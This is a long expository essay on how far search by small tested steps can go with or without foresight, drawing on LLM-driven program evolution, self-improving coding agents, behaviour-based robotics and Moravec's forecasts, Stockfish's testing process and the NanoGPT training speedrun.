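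AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals from its language model, while FunSearch needed millions. AlphaEvolve's better model is only part of the reason. It also puts far more information in its prompts, can change hundreds of lines of code instead of FunSearch's 10 to 20, and can spend hours testing one program, a step FunSearch had to finish within 20 minutes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this general kind, from 1969, needed 49. The program that found the new method was 15 changes away from the starting program. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. At Google, it found a better way to divide up a calculation used in training Gemini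 models. This made the calculation 23% faster and shortened training by 1%.

### Taking parts of the search away

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the loop matter by removing them one at a time on two of the mathematical problems. The results got worse when they used only a small language model, left out background information, or started every proposal from the original program instead of an improved one. So both knowledge and building on earlier improvements helped on these problems.

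In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) looked more closely at how to choose the parent program. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Always starting from the original program gave the worst results. Always starting from the best program so far gave quick gains that soon levelled off, as expected of a search that only climbs. The best rule favoured programs with high scores and few offspring, so the search kept returning to designs it had rarely built on. With this rule, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's packing within 150 evaluations, reaching a sum of 2.63598 against 2.63586.

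ShinkaEvolve also compares each proposal with the programs it already has and rejects near-copies before running them. This filter made the search much more efficient. It uses very little foresight, because it predicts only that a test would reveal nothing new.

None of these comparisons includes random changes to the code. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) comes closest. It compares sampling different programs from a language model with randomly changing the model's internal numbers, and finds that sampling programs works better. Random edits to ordinary code would almost certainly do far worse, because most of them would stop the program from running. In Avida, by contrast, any sequence of instructions runs, even if it does nothing useful. The advantage of a language model over blind mutation is therefore probably very large, but these studies don't measure it.

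The value of the archive is more disputed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two much simpler methods. One repeatedly asks a language model for a new program and keeps the best. The other shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve tried 500 to 800 programs per problem on this budget. On ten programming contests with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat it on eight.

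Repeatedly asking a language model is informed search, because every answer draws on what the model has learned. If the model can get close to a good solution in one attempt, selection can add little.

But the simple methods may fall behind when a good solution takes many steps. When the task was to make as many equal spheres as possible touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, the simple methods 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this comparison isn't fair either. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a naive method needed more than twice as many evaluations to match its full system on the 26-circle problem. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* objects that the simple methods did worse than the established systems on all three problem types it examined. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per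 mathematical problem, so luck may have affected some of the scores.

Their more important finding is about the choices people make before the search begins. For one problem, about a mathematical inequality where lower values are better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to make it easier to search and to allow a wider class of solutions, and every method reached 0.3482, an additional gain about twenty times as large. The new formulation changed the landscape, as the rewards in Avida did, and finding it took human foresight.

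The instructions matter too. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as thinking about the corners and varying the sizes of the circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this advice, but in only one of three without it. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence, but it shows how easily the effect of hints in a prompt can be mistaken for a difference between search methods.

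The number of trials also doesn't measure how long a search takes. *The Little Scientist* (2026) points out that a search by mutation can test many changes at once, while a search that tests hypotheses must wait for each result before choosing the next experiment. Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods took one to three hours per mathematical problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. A laboratory with plenty of computers might therefore finish sooner with a less informed search, even though it needs more trials.

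### Agents that rewrite their own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The experiment started with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The agent studied its own failures on a set of programming tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined an archive from which later versions could start.

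After 80 such changes, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, and the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as editing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and picking the best. The gains also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 19% to 59.5% on SWE-bench with the improved agent.

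Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of the experiment. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never helped make further improvements. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. In the second, there was no archive, and each change built on the latest working version. A bad change then made later progress harder, because the search couldn't return to an earlier design.

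The line that led to the best agent passed through two versions that scored lower than their parents. An archive lets a search build on a lower-scoring version without predicting that it will lead to improvement, because the search also keeps the better version. However, these two versions may not have been worse than their parents. On 60 tasks, a score of around 30% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so an agent can easily score lower than its parent by chance.

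Luck also affects which designs look best. When Gideoni and colleagues searched for ways to organise a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems, the winning designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on new problems. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five points, and did better on the new problems than any of the winning designs. The search had picked designs that happened to do well in a few noisy tests. More careful retesting fixed much of this, but a search by small steps can then use much of its budget confirming that a step was an improvement.

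Later systems have tried to improve the choice of parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can therefore be a good parent if its descendants do well. Natural selection can't make this kind of forecast. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a successor called Hyperagents, in which the system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

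### What it is worth to know the next step

A more direct way to measure the value of foresight is to tell a searcher what the next improvement is. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) did this with the record programs from a competition to train a copy of GPT-2, a small language model, in the shortest time. In each of 19 tasks, an AI agent received one record program and had to make it faster. Some agents also received a description of the change that had produced the next record, written as *pseudocode* (an outline of the program in simplified code), a plain-text explanation, or a short paper.

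The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovered. If one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, an agent that cuts the time to nine minutes has recovered half of the speedup. The ranges below cover five ways of organising the search.

| Description of the next step | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% |
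| pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| plain text | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| all three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Pseudocode at least doubled the share of the speedup that o3-mini recovered. The plain-text explanation described the same improvement but helped much less, so knowing which improvement to make was of little use without the details. Even with the pseudocode, o3-mini recovered less than half of the speedup, while a perfect programmer would have recovered all of it. This suggests that implementing the improvement was as much of an obstacle as choosing it.

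DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single description than with none. It often tried the complicated change and produced a program that didn't work, while without a description it often left the code unchanged. More information could also hurt. One record relied on a programming tool that may have been too new for the models to know about, but when Zhao and colleagues added its documentation to the prompt, the share that o3-mini recovered fell from 10% to 6%.

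They also tested whether an agent could follow a chain of improvements. o3-mini received all three descriptions at every step but had to build on its own previous program instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup and about 20% of the second, compared with about 60% of the second when it started from the human program. It recovered none of the third. Good information about each step was not enough, probably because later improvements relied on parts the agent had failed to build properly.

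These models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the percentages no longer measure what AI can do. The comparison between the conditions is still useful, because each model worked on the same programs with and without the descriptions. Stronger models should waste fewer good hints through programming errors, but they may also find more of the improvements without hints, so hints could become more or less valuable.

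### Proposers that may have read the answers

The records in this competition are public, and many may have been online before the models' training ended, so an agent that improves a program without a hint might be remembering the answer. This objection applies to all searches that use language models. For example, Avida's populations went through millions of programs before they produced the function EQU, but a current model could probably write it in one attempt because it is a textbook exercise. Doing so would not show that the model can discover new functions.

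Memory can't explain all the results. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications didn't appear in any text before the system found it. The Gemini models that Gideoni and colleagues used were trained on data only up to January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve's results came out. The methods often seem to miss even published answers. Mathematicians already had an arrangement of 592 spheres for the 11-dimensional problem, but the simple methods stopped at 438. Without a description, the agents in the speedrunning tasks recovered at most a fifth of the speedup, regardless of what their training data contained.

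A model's training can also supply methods without supplying the answer. ShinkaEvolve's best program for the circle problem starts from a spiral and combines two optimisation techniques that people had used for decades. The features that the Darwin Gödel Machine added to its agents were also familiar to software engineers. Choosing and combining known methods is foresight, of the kind an engineer uses when importing a part. But the count of 150 evaluations excludes the trials that people needed to develop those methods, just as the count of 16 protein variants excludes natural evolution.

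*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tests DeepEvolve, a system that can search the scientific literature between rounds, with and without that ability. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the starting program scored 0.791. Without literature search, the best score rose to 0.797 in the first generation and then stopped improving. With it, the score reached 0.815 by the fifth generation, a gain four times as large. Both versions used a language model already trained on a large body of text, so the comparison measures only the value of further reading. To measure the rest of informed search's advantage over blind search, researchers would need a problem whose solution and main methods are both missing from the model's training data, and would have to run the same search on it with random changes.

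## Robots built step by step

Robotics is the field where researchers deliberately followed the incremental plan, even though a computer can test thousands of programs in the time an early robot took to cross a room. Moravec hoped to get from insect-like robots to human-like ones through a series of useful machines. From the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned a similar idea into a strict method. Each robot had to be a complete creature that could cope with an ordinary office from the start, and each new ability had to build on abilities that already worked.

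### One layer of behaviour at a time

Earlier robots usually ran a sequence of programs. One turned camera images into a model of the room, another planned a route through the model, and another drove the motors. The robot couldn't do anything until all of them worked. Brooks divided the job by behaviour instead, so that each layer of control connected sensors to motors and did something useful by itself.

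His first robot of this kind, Allen, measured distances with sonar. Its bottom layer moved it away from nearby objects and stopped it if something was directly ahead. With only this layer, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until someone came close, then moved off. A second layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds, which made the robot wander. A third made it look for distant places and head for them.

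The layers ran at the same time, and no central program chose between them. The second layer picked a direction, combined it with the push away from nearby objects, and sent the result to the motors, overriding the bottom layer's command. If someone stepped into Allen's path while the third layer was taking it across a room, the lower layers steered the robot around the person. The third layer then measured how far the robot had strayed and corrected its course.

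Brooks's group debugged each layer in the real building before adding the next, so each addition left them with a working robot. Brooks called this a crude analogy to evolution, which has no debugging stage. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he contrasted his approach with traditional AI. Traditional programs reasoned impressively in simplified settings, and their builders hoped to make them work in the real world later. Brooks's robots already worked there but did only simple things, and he hoped to extend them to harder ones. Around the same time, he admitted that nothing anyone had built came close to the field's dreams.

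Herbert, another robot from his laboratory, wandered around offices collecting soda cans. It stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours exchanged no messages. When the wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm detected the lack of motion and began to reach. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. Once the hand held a can, the robot followed different rules at doorways that led it back to where it had started, though an onlooker could easily think it was following a map.

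Herbert's parts worked well separately, and the robot picked up cans more than a hundred times in tests. But Brooks described only one demonstration of the whole job, and a later critic knew of no record of a flawless run. The layers were also less independent than planned. Upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a basic behaviour could force engineers to redesign the whole controller. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review of Brooks's work, quotes a description of the robots as "patch upon patch upon kludge". Some uphill paths in Kaznatcheev's landscapes are so long for the same reason, since the best setting for one part depends on the settings of others. Brooks's group also tried to produce new behaviours by simulated evolution, but failed.

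### Could a robot without concepts make tea?

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that such robots could do far more than AI researchers had assumed, but he doubted that adding more layers of the same kind would lead to human abilities. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), he attributed to Brooks the view that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh used "concept" to mean the ability to recognise what different things have in common and apply it to new cases, including imaginary ones. Someone who has the concept "red" can think about a red apple without ever having seen one.

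Kirsh argues that solving a jigsaw puzzle requires no concepts. The player only has to look closely at the pieces and the gap, and a piece that fits now never blocks another later. A robot can therefore go from one good move to the next without looking ahead, just as a search can climb a hill that has no valleys. Making tea for guests is different because the robot can't learn everything it needs by looking harder at one cup. The number of guests determines how much water and how many cups to bring, and the plates must stay stable on the tray all the way to the parlour.

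His other examples include predicting what another person will do, preparing for something out of sight, and following advice given from the adviser's point of view. They all require the robot to deal with more than its sensors currently detect. A household robot choosing a midnight snack would also have to weigh taste, diet and appearance, so a simple ranking of hunger above thirst wouldn't be enough.

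Kirsh also questioned how the layers would grow. A robot that recognises a cola can by a red streak and a shiny curve has learned little that helps with a coffee cup. Engineers can add a layer for cups and another for the next object, until the controller becomes so complicated that they redesign it around what the objects have in common. Kirsh accepted this as engineering, but the engineers are the ones using concepts to find the general solution, and the robot gets only the result. It can't do the same work when it meets an object they didn't plan for.

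Brooks said his robots could have partial internal models as long as no central program managed them, and that critics were wrong to say he had ruled out all models. Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in his laboratory, stored each landmark in an office as a small active circuit. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated that landmark's circuit. The signal spread through neighbouring circuits to the one for Toto's current position, where it indicated which way to go for the shortest route.

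Toto shows that a layered robot can plan a route, which many critics had doubted. But its map of landmarks doesn't help with Kirsh's harder examples, such as counting guests or taking advice. Brooks expected thought to emerge as robots and their surroundings became more complex, and he called this an empirical question. In *From earwigs to humans* (1997), he acknowledged that the work so far had mostly imitated insects and involved very little handling of objects. By then he had also stopped following the animal sequence. In 1993 his laboratory began building Cog, a robot with a human-like head, torso and arms, without first building a robot lizard or mouse.

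### Moravec's timetable

Moravec's version of the plan is easier to test because he published dates. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he calculated that matching a human brain would take a computer a million times more powerful than the medium-sized machines of that time. Computers were improving a thousandfold per decade, so he expected human equivalence in twenty years. He expected robots to move and perceive about as well as a shrew or a hummingbird in less than ten years.

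In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) moved his forecast for human-level robots to the 2030s and divided the path to them into four generations. His 2000 paper specified how much computing power each generation would need, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Generation | Dates given in 1991 | MIPS given in 2000 | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| lizard-like | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | follows programs for almost any simple chore |
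| mouse-like | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | learns from success and failure |
| monkey-like | 2020–2030 | 5 million | rehearses tasks in simulation |
| human-like | 2030–2040 | 100 million | reasons and generalises |

He explained the differences with the example of a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. If a lizard-like robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet, it will keep doing so until the owner moves it or the manufacturer changes the program. A mouse-like robot gradually learns to use its other arm. A monkey-like robot bangs its elbow only in simulation and gets the real meal right the first time.

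Lack of computing power doesn't explain why the lizard-like generation missed its date. Ordinary personal computers passed 5,000 MIPS in the early 2000s. In 2025 Nvidia released Jetson Thor, a robot computer that it advertises at about 2,000 trillion operations per second. Moravec's figure for a human brain was 100 trillion instructions per second. Thor's operations are much simpler than those instructions, but even after a large discount for that, it has far more computing power than a lizard. Moravec thought computing power had been holding robots back, but it has since grown much faster than their competence.

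Some abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec expected. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a controller for a four-legged robot in simulation and then ran it on the real machine. Robots could therefore rehearse some movements in simulation, as Moravec expected of his third generation, before any robot was as broadly useful as he expected the first generation to be.

### Steps that customers would buy

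Moravec expected each generation to pay for the next, so a robot had to sell as well as work. In 2000 he counted only about ten thousand commercial mobile robots worldwide. Most followed wires that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install under factory floors. Newer ones could navigate by walls, doorways and markers, and many companies wanted them for transport, cleaning and security patrols. But most buyers lost interest when they learned that every route change required a specialist programmer. Moravec wrote that these machines succeeded technically but "fizzled commercially".

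Small improvements made some robots extremely reliable. Their makers fixed the most frequent failure, then the next most frequent, until the robots ran for years without a fault. But this worked only on routes laid out in advance, and a blocked corridor could still confuse the robot.

Showing that a robot is reliable is slow too. If missteps happen at random, a maker has to run one robot for 18 months without a misstep to be 95% sure that missteps average at least six months apart. Eighteen robots can complete the test in a month, but the maker may have to start again after changing the control program. A software developer can often test a change in seconds.

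Moravec planned to solve the installation problem with a basketball-sized "navigation head" that would turn existing trucks and floor scrubbers into robots. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which sells driverless industrial vehicles that find their way with cameras. Kiva Systems, also founded in 2003, avoided most of the problem by putting coded stickers on warehouse floors and keeping people out, so its robots only had to drive from sticker to sticker. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012, now has the largest fleet of warehouse robots, and announced its millionth robot in 2025. Changing the building was a better business, but it did less to develop robots that can work anywhere.

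Home vacuum cleaners also succeeded with less ability than Moravec expected. He imagined a $1,000 machine that would learn its way around a house and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. In 2002 iRobot, which Brooks had co-founded, launched the Roomba for about $200. It had no map and bounced around the room, changing direction when it hit something. A Roomba stuck under a sofa wasted a minute of its owner's time, whereas a lost factory truck could stop production or roll over someone's foot. iRobot did not sell a Roomba that could both map a home and empty itself until 2018, when it charged $949.

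Moravec thought robot vacuum cleaners would soon lead to machines that could dust, scrub and pick things up, but for two decades they didn't. An arm makes a vacuum cleaner more expensive and, until it works reliably, hardly more useful, so early models with arms may be a worse buy than those without. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a model with a small arm that can lift a sock. That December, iRobot filed for bankruptcy after losing much of its market to cheaper rivals. Even tens of millions of sales may not give a company the money or the reason to build the next generation of robots.

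### General-purpose robots

A general design can be harder to get working than a limited one, as Moravec's laboratory found in the 1980s. It designed a robot called Pluto for "maximum generality", with three wheel assemblies that steered and drove independently. Nobody could work out how to control them together, and Pluto hardly moved. The team then built Neptune, a much simpler robot, which crossed a room five times as fast as the Stanford Cart.

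Companies that build humanoid robots are again trying to build general-purpose machines. They argue that a robot with a human shape can use the tools, stairs and kitchens that people already have. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent 11 months at a BMW factory loading sheet metal, which is a single task. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, a 1X employee can control it remotely.

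Other companies develop software for many kinds of robot. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that wheeled robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they often made mistakes. All these accounts come from the companies themselves. Even if they are accurate, at the end of 2025 nobody was selling a robot that could do almost any simple chore by itself. Moravec had expected such robots by about 2010.

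### Mathematics before housework

Machines gained other abilities much sooner. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Evolution produced these abilities in the opposite order. Animals could move skilfully through a cluttered world hundreds of millions of years before any of them did mathematics.

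Moravec partly expected this. In 1991, he wrote that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, and only seems harder because people are bad at it. Computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level, while robotics could offer only a complicated, unreliable machine for moving the pieces. But Moravec thought reasoning programs would lack common sense until robots gave them a working model of the everyday world. For example, a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Language models have since learned a great deal about everyday objects, including bicycles, without physical contact with them.

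Brooks went further and claimed that higher intellect must be built on perception and movement. Language models are evidence against this, although they learned from text written by people who could see and move.

The reversal isn't evidence against building AI in small steps, because engineers don't have to follow the order in which animals evolved. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that AI researchers didn't need robots and could study complete agents in software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and need less expertise. In the five hours the Stanford Cart took to cross one obstacle course, a researcher could run a one-second software test 18,000 times. Developers of language models also had a huge supply of existing text, while robot developers have to record most of their training data themselves. Language and programming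 probably advanced first because each small improvement took less time, money and data collection.

The reversal weakens Moravec's use of vertebrate evolution as a guide. If machines skip the lizard and mouse stages, we can no longer infer that they can reach the next stage just because animals did.

Robots have started to benefit from the early progress in language. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, which controls a robot arm with a network that first learned from text and images on the web. It succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for the previous model. When someone asked for the extinct animal, it could pick out a toy dinosaur. This ability is close to what Kirsh meant by using a concept, and it came from outside robotics. Kirsh had allowed that a system might have concepts even if an engineer could find no symbols inside it.

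It's less clear how much this helps with dexterity. Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from videos of people, because skilled hands depend on touch and nobody has a collection of touch data comparable to the text and images on the web. If he is right, developers will have to collect that data with physical hands, and each trial will take as long as the movement.

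## Chess engines and training speed records, change by change

Some software projects learn within hours whether a change worked, while a robot builder may wait months. These projects also publish every change they accept, so anyone can follow a long series of small changes one at a time. The developers of the chess program Stockfish have worked this way since 2013, and contestants in a race to train a small language model have done much the same since 2024.

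### How Stockfish tests a change

Volunteers have developed Stockfish, a free chess program, since 2008. Like most chess programs of that time, it had two main parts. A search went through millions of positions per second, and an evaluation gave positions a score. Programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, with points for features such as a safe king or an advanced pawn.

In 2013 the programmer Gary Linscott set up Fishtest, a server that tests proposed changes on volunteers' computers. The changed program plays fast games against the current version, with about ten seconds per side. They play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither gains from an opening that favours one colour.

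The server runs games until the results are 19 times as probable under one of two hypotheses as under the other. The hypotheses might be that the change adds nothing and that it adds two points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. The change passes or fails depending on which hypothesis the results favor. A change that adds nothing passes about one time in 20. Any change that passes must then pass a second test with games about six times as long, so one that adds nothing passes both at most about once in 400.

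A gain of two Elo points raises the expected score only from 50% to 50.3%. Nobody could notice that by watching games, and a test often takes tens of thousands of them to detect it. Only a small minority of proposed changes pass, although many come from people who know the program extremely well. Their foresight makes good changes more common than among random edits, but it isn't nearly good enough to replace the test.

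Developers also propose removing code, and Fishtest accepts a removal if the program seems to play about as well without that code. A search that kept only improvements would never make these changes, which leave a simpler program that is easier to improve later.

Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in its first year on Fishtest, enough to score two thirds of the game points against the version from the start of that year. By the mid-2020s, it had gained several hundred Elo points in total.

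### A challenge from outside

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess. It played against itself, and its neural network learned from those games to evaluate positions and suggest moves. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than the 2016 version of Stockfish. In a match of 1,000 games that DeepMind published a year later, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

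That score means a lead of about 50 points, less than half of what Stockfish had gained in its first year on Fishtest. The programs also ran on different hardware, so the size of the lead doesn't mean much. Surprisingly, AlphaZero had overtaken years of carefully tested increments without being told what good chess looks like. Linscott later started Leela Chess Zero, a public project based on the same method. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer championship.

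Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network too, but a very small one. Yu Nasu had designed it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Moving a piece changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the first layer's previous result instead of calculating it again. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor, which let Stockfish keep its deep search. When the developers added it in August 2020, Stockfish gained more than 80 rating points, as much as 40 changes worth two points each. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written evaluation.

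Like any other change, the network had to beat the current version of Stockfish, and an early, badly trained network would have failed on Fishtest. The developers avoided this problem by doing the work outside the main program. Shogi programmers had already done the design work, and a volunteer adapted the network in a separate copy of Stockfish until it was strong enough to import. The old evaluation also helped, because the first networks learned from positions it had scored.

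Small changes around the new evaluation then continued to add up. According to the project's release notes, the June 2023 version gained up to 50 points over its predecessor, and the September 2024 version gained up to 46.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that chess is one example of a general pattern. In his account, programs built on researchers' knowledge of a subject improve quickly at first but then level off, and general methods that benefit from more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake them.

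Stockfish's evaluation fits the pattern well. Its developers understood chess and tested every change, but a network could still replace the result. Their judgement about methods mattered a great deal, though. Nasu had to see that a weak network run millions of times could be more useful than a strong one run thousands of times. Leela spends far more computation on each position, yet Stockfish has won most of their championship matches since 2020. Stockfish's search also still uses many hand-tuned rules about which moves to skip.

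Some knowledge of chess also survived. The original network's inputs pair each piece with the position of a king, because a piece's value often depends on where the king stands. Sutton's lesson is therefore a warning about one use of foresight, telling a program what good play looks like, and designers still need foresight to choose a method that can learn good play.

### Training a small language model faster

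The NanoGPT speedrun, which Zhao and colleagues used for their hint experiment, is closer to AI development than chess is. Contestants race to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its average error on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. At that level, the model typically gives the correct next *token*, a word or part of a word, a probability of about 4%. Each record holder publishes their program, and the next contestant starts from it.

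*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lets contestants change almost anything except the text and its order. Results vary from run to run, so contestants must repeat the training often enough to show, at the 1% significance level, that the program reaches the target on average.

The first program, based on work by Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 77 records by 36 contributors had cut the time to 1.43 minutes. That is 31 times as fast, although the average record cut the time by only about 4%.

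The record time fell 15-fold in the first eight months, then stayed near three minutes for about half a year. Contestants began setting records again in the summer of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from this period and estimates that none saved more than four seconds. One change resized a list of fewer than 100 numbers and saved about 1.5 seconds, for reasons the contributors didn't fully understand.

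### A borrowed library and a new optimiser

Record 12, from November 2024, shows how much a simple change can achieve. Language models use *attention*, a calculation that compares each token with earlier ones. The previous record program processed text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. Then PyTorch, the software library the contestants use, added a feature called FlexAttention, which lets programmers specify which tokens to compare and skips most of the rest. One contestant used it to process about 64,000 tokens at a time, and training time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. FlexAttention is sophisticated, but the contestant mainly had to switch to it.

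Record 3, from the month before, required a new idea, an optimiser called Muon. An *optimiser* is the part of a training program that uses the gradient to calculate how to adjust the network's weights. The weights in a layer form a table of numbers, or matrix, and so do the adjustments. A few patterns in the adjustments are often much stronger than the others, so the weak patterns hardly affect the network. Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong.

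In mathematical terms, a matrix of adjustments G equals a product USVᵀ, in which S contains the strength of each pattern. Muon replaces G with roughly UVᵀ, which keeps the patterns but sets all their strengths close to 1. Calculating this exactly would take too long. Muon instead puts every strength x through the formula

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

five times in a row. It can do this with matrix multiplications alone, which the chips perform very quickly. Two patterns with strengths of 0.9 and 0.05 come out at about 0.68 and 0.76.

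Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. According to Jordan, it helps the model learn about 1.5 times as much from the same amount of text and adds less than 2% to the running time. The idea came partly from theory. The researcher Jeremy Bernstein sent the contestants a draft paper that suggested this way of approximating UVᵀ. They worked out many of the details by experiment, some of them in an earlier speed competition on image recognition. Their formula leaves the strengths anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.1 instead of bringing them all to exactly 1. Experiments showed that this hardly affects training, and the program needs fewer rounds of the formula as a result.

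Muon was based on a deep idea, but it was still an increment because it changed one part of a working program and had to pass the usual test. It also made simpler improvements possible. A week later, a better version of Muon cut the time to 22.3 minutes. Another record-setting run spread Muon's calculations over the eight chips, and the time fell from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes.

### Where the speedup came from

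In April 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a classification of all 77 records. A researcher reviewed the code changes with an AI coding assistant and judged how obvious each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, and deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. Because speedups multiply, their contributions are best compared using logarithms, which attribute 88% of the progress to the shallow and moderate ideas.

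| Where the idea came from | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| imported from a paper or library | 6.7x | a faster attention library |
| adapted with significant changes | 3.0x | a pattern of connections from another type of network |
| invented for the speedrun | 1.6x | Muon |

Muon's first record alone was a 1.26-fold speedup, about half of the progress from invented ideas on the same logarithmic measure.

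These figures support Moravec's claim that small steps can go a long way without great new theories, but the contestants relied heavily on ideas that other people had invented. The classification measures only how much the contestants had to invent themselves, which is much less than the total invention the result required.

It may also understate the value of their inventions. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, because many published ideas had not yet been tried. A third of the later records came from inventions, but by then the program was much harder to improve. The speedup also doesn't reflect an idea's value elsewhere. For example, the developers of two much larger language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, also adopted Muon.

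### The attempts that failed

The list of records contains only the ideas that worked. Three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas before they submitted an improvement in May 2026, and one of them, who blogs as djdumpling, described the failures. Several newer optimisers did badly because they needed more than the 1,500 or so training steps in a record run. Making part of the network half as wide saved about 13 seconds but left the error above the target. Several other changes forced the software to prepare its calculations again, which took longer than the changes saved.

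The idea that worked was to subtract redundant information from the output of attention, which for each token includes some information about that token that the network already has. The students first subtracted all of it in three layers, which left the error just above 3.28. They then let training decide how much to subtract in each of 36 places, starting from zero. The model learned slightly better, so they could cut 30 of its 1,440 scheduled steps. The change took about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds, which brought the record to 81.2 seconds.

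In djdumpling's view, the idea worked because it added something instead of replacing an existing part. A replacement has to beat a part that people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. The students' new settings gave the search a direction that nobody had explored, much as Kaznatcheev's evolving population could get around a valley by changing a third gene. Gradient-based training could then find good values for the settings in a single run.

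But this also means that contestants may reject good replacements too early. A new optimiser may need different settings throughout the program before it beats the old one, and most people won't tune all of them for an idea that looks worse on the first try. We can't tell from the published records how many good designs contestants abandoned this way.

Even experienced contestants can't predict very well what will work. One who found many of the 2025 improvements first tried to predict how each idea would turn out, but it proved more useful to ask only whether an idea was plausible and then test it as soon as possible.

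### Seven hundred trials in two days

In March 2026 Karpathy gave this kind of work to an AI agent, in a system he called autoresearch (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The agent could change one file of a program for training a small language model, and had one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. In two days it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster, an average gain of about half a percent per change.

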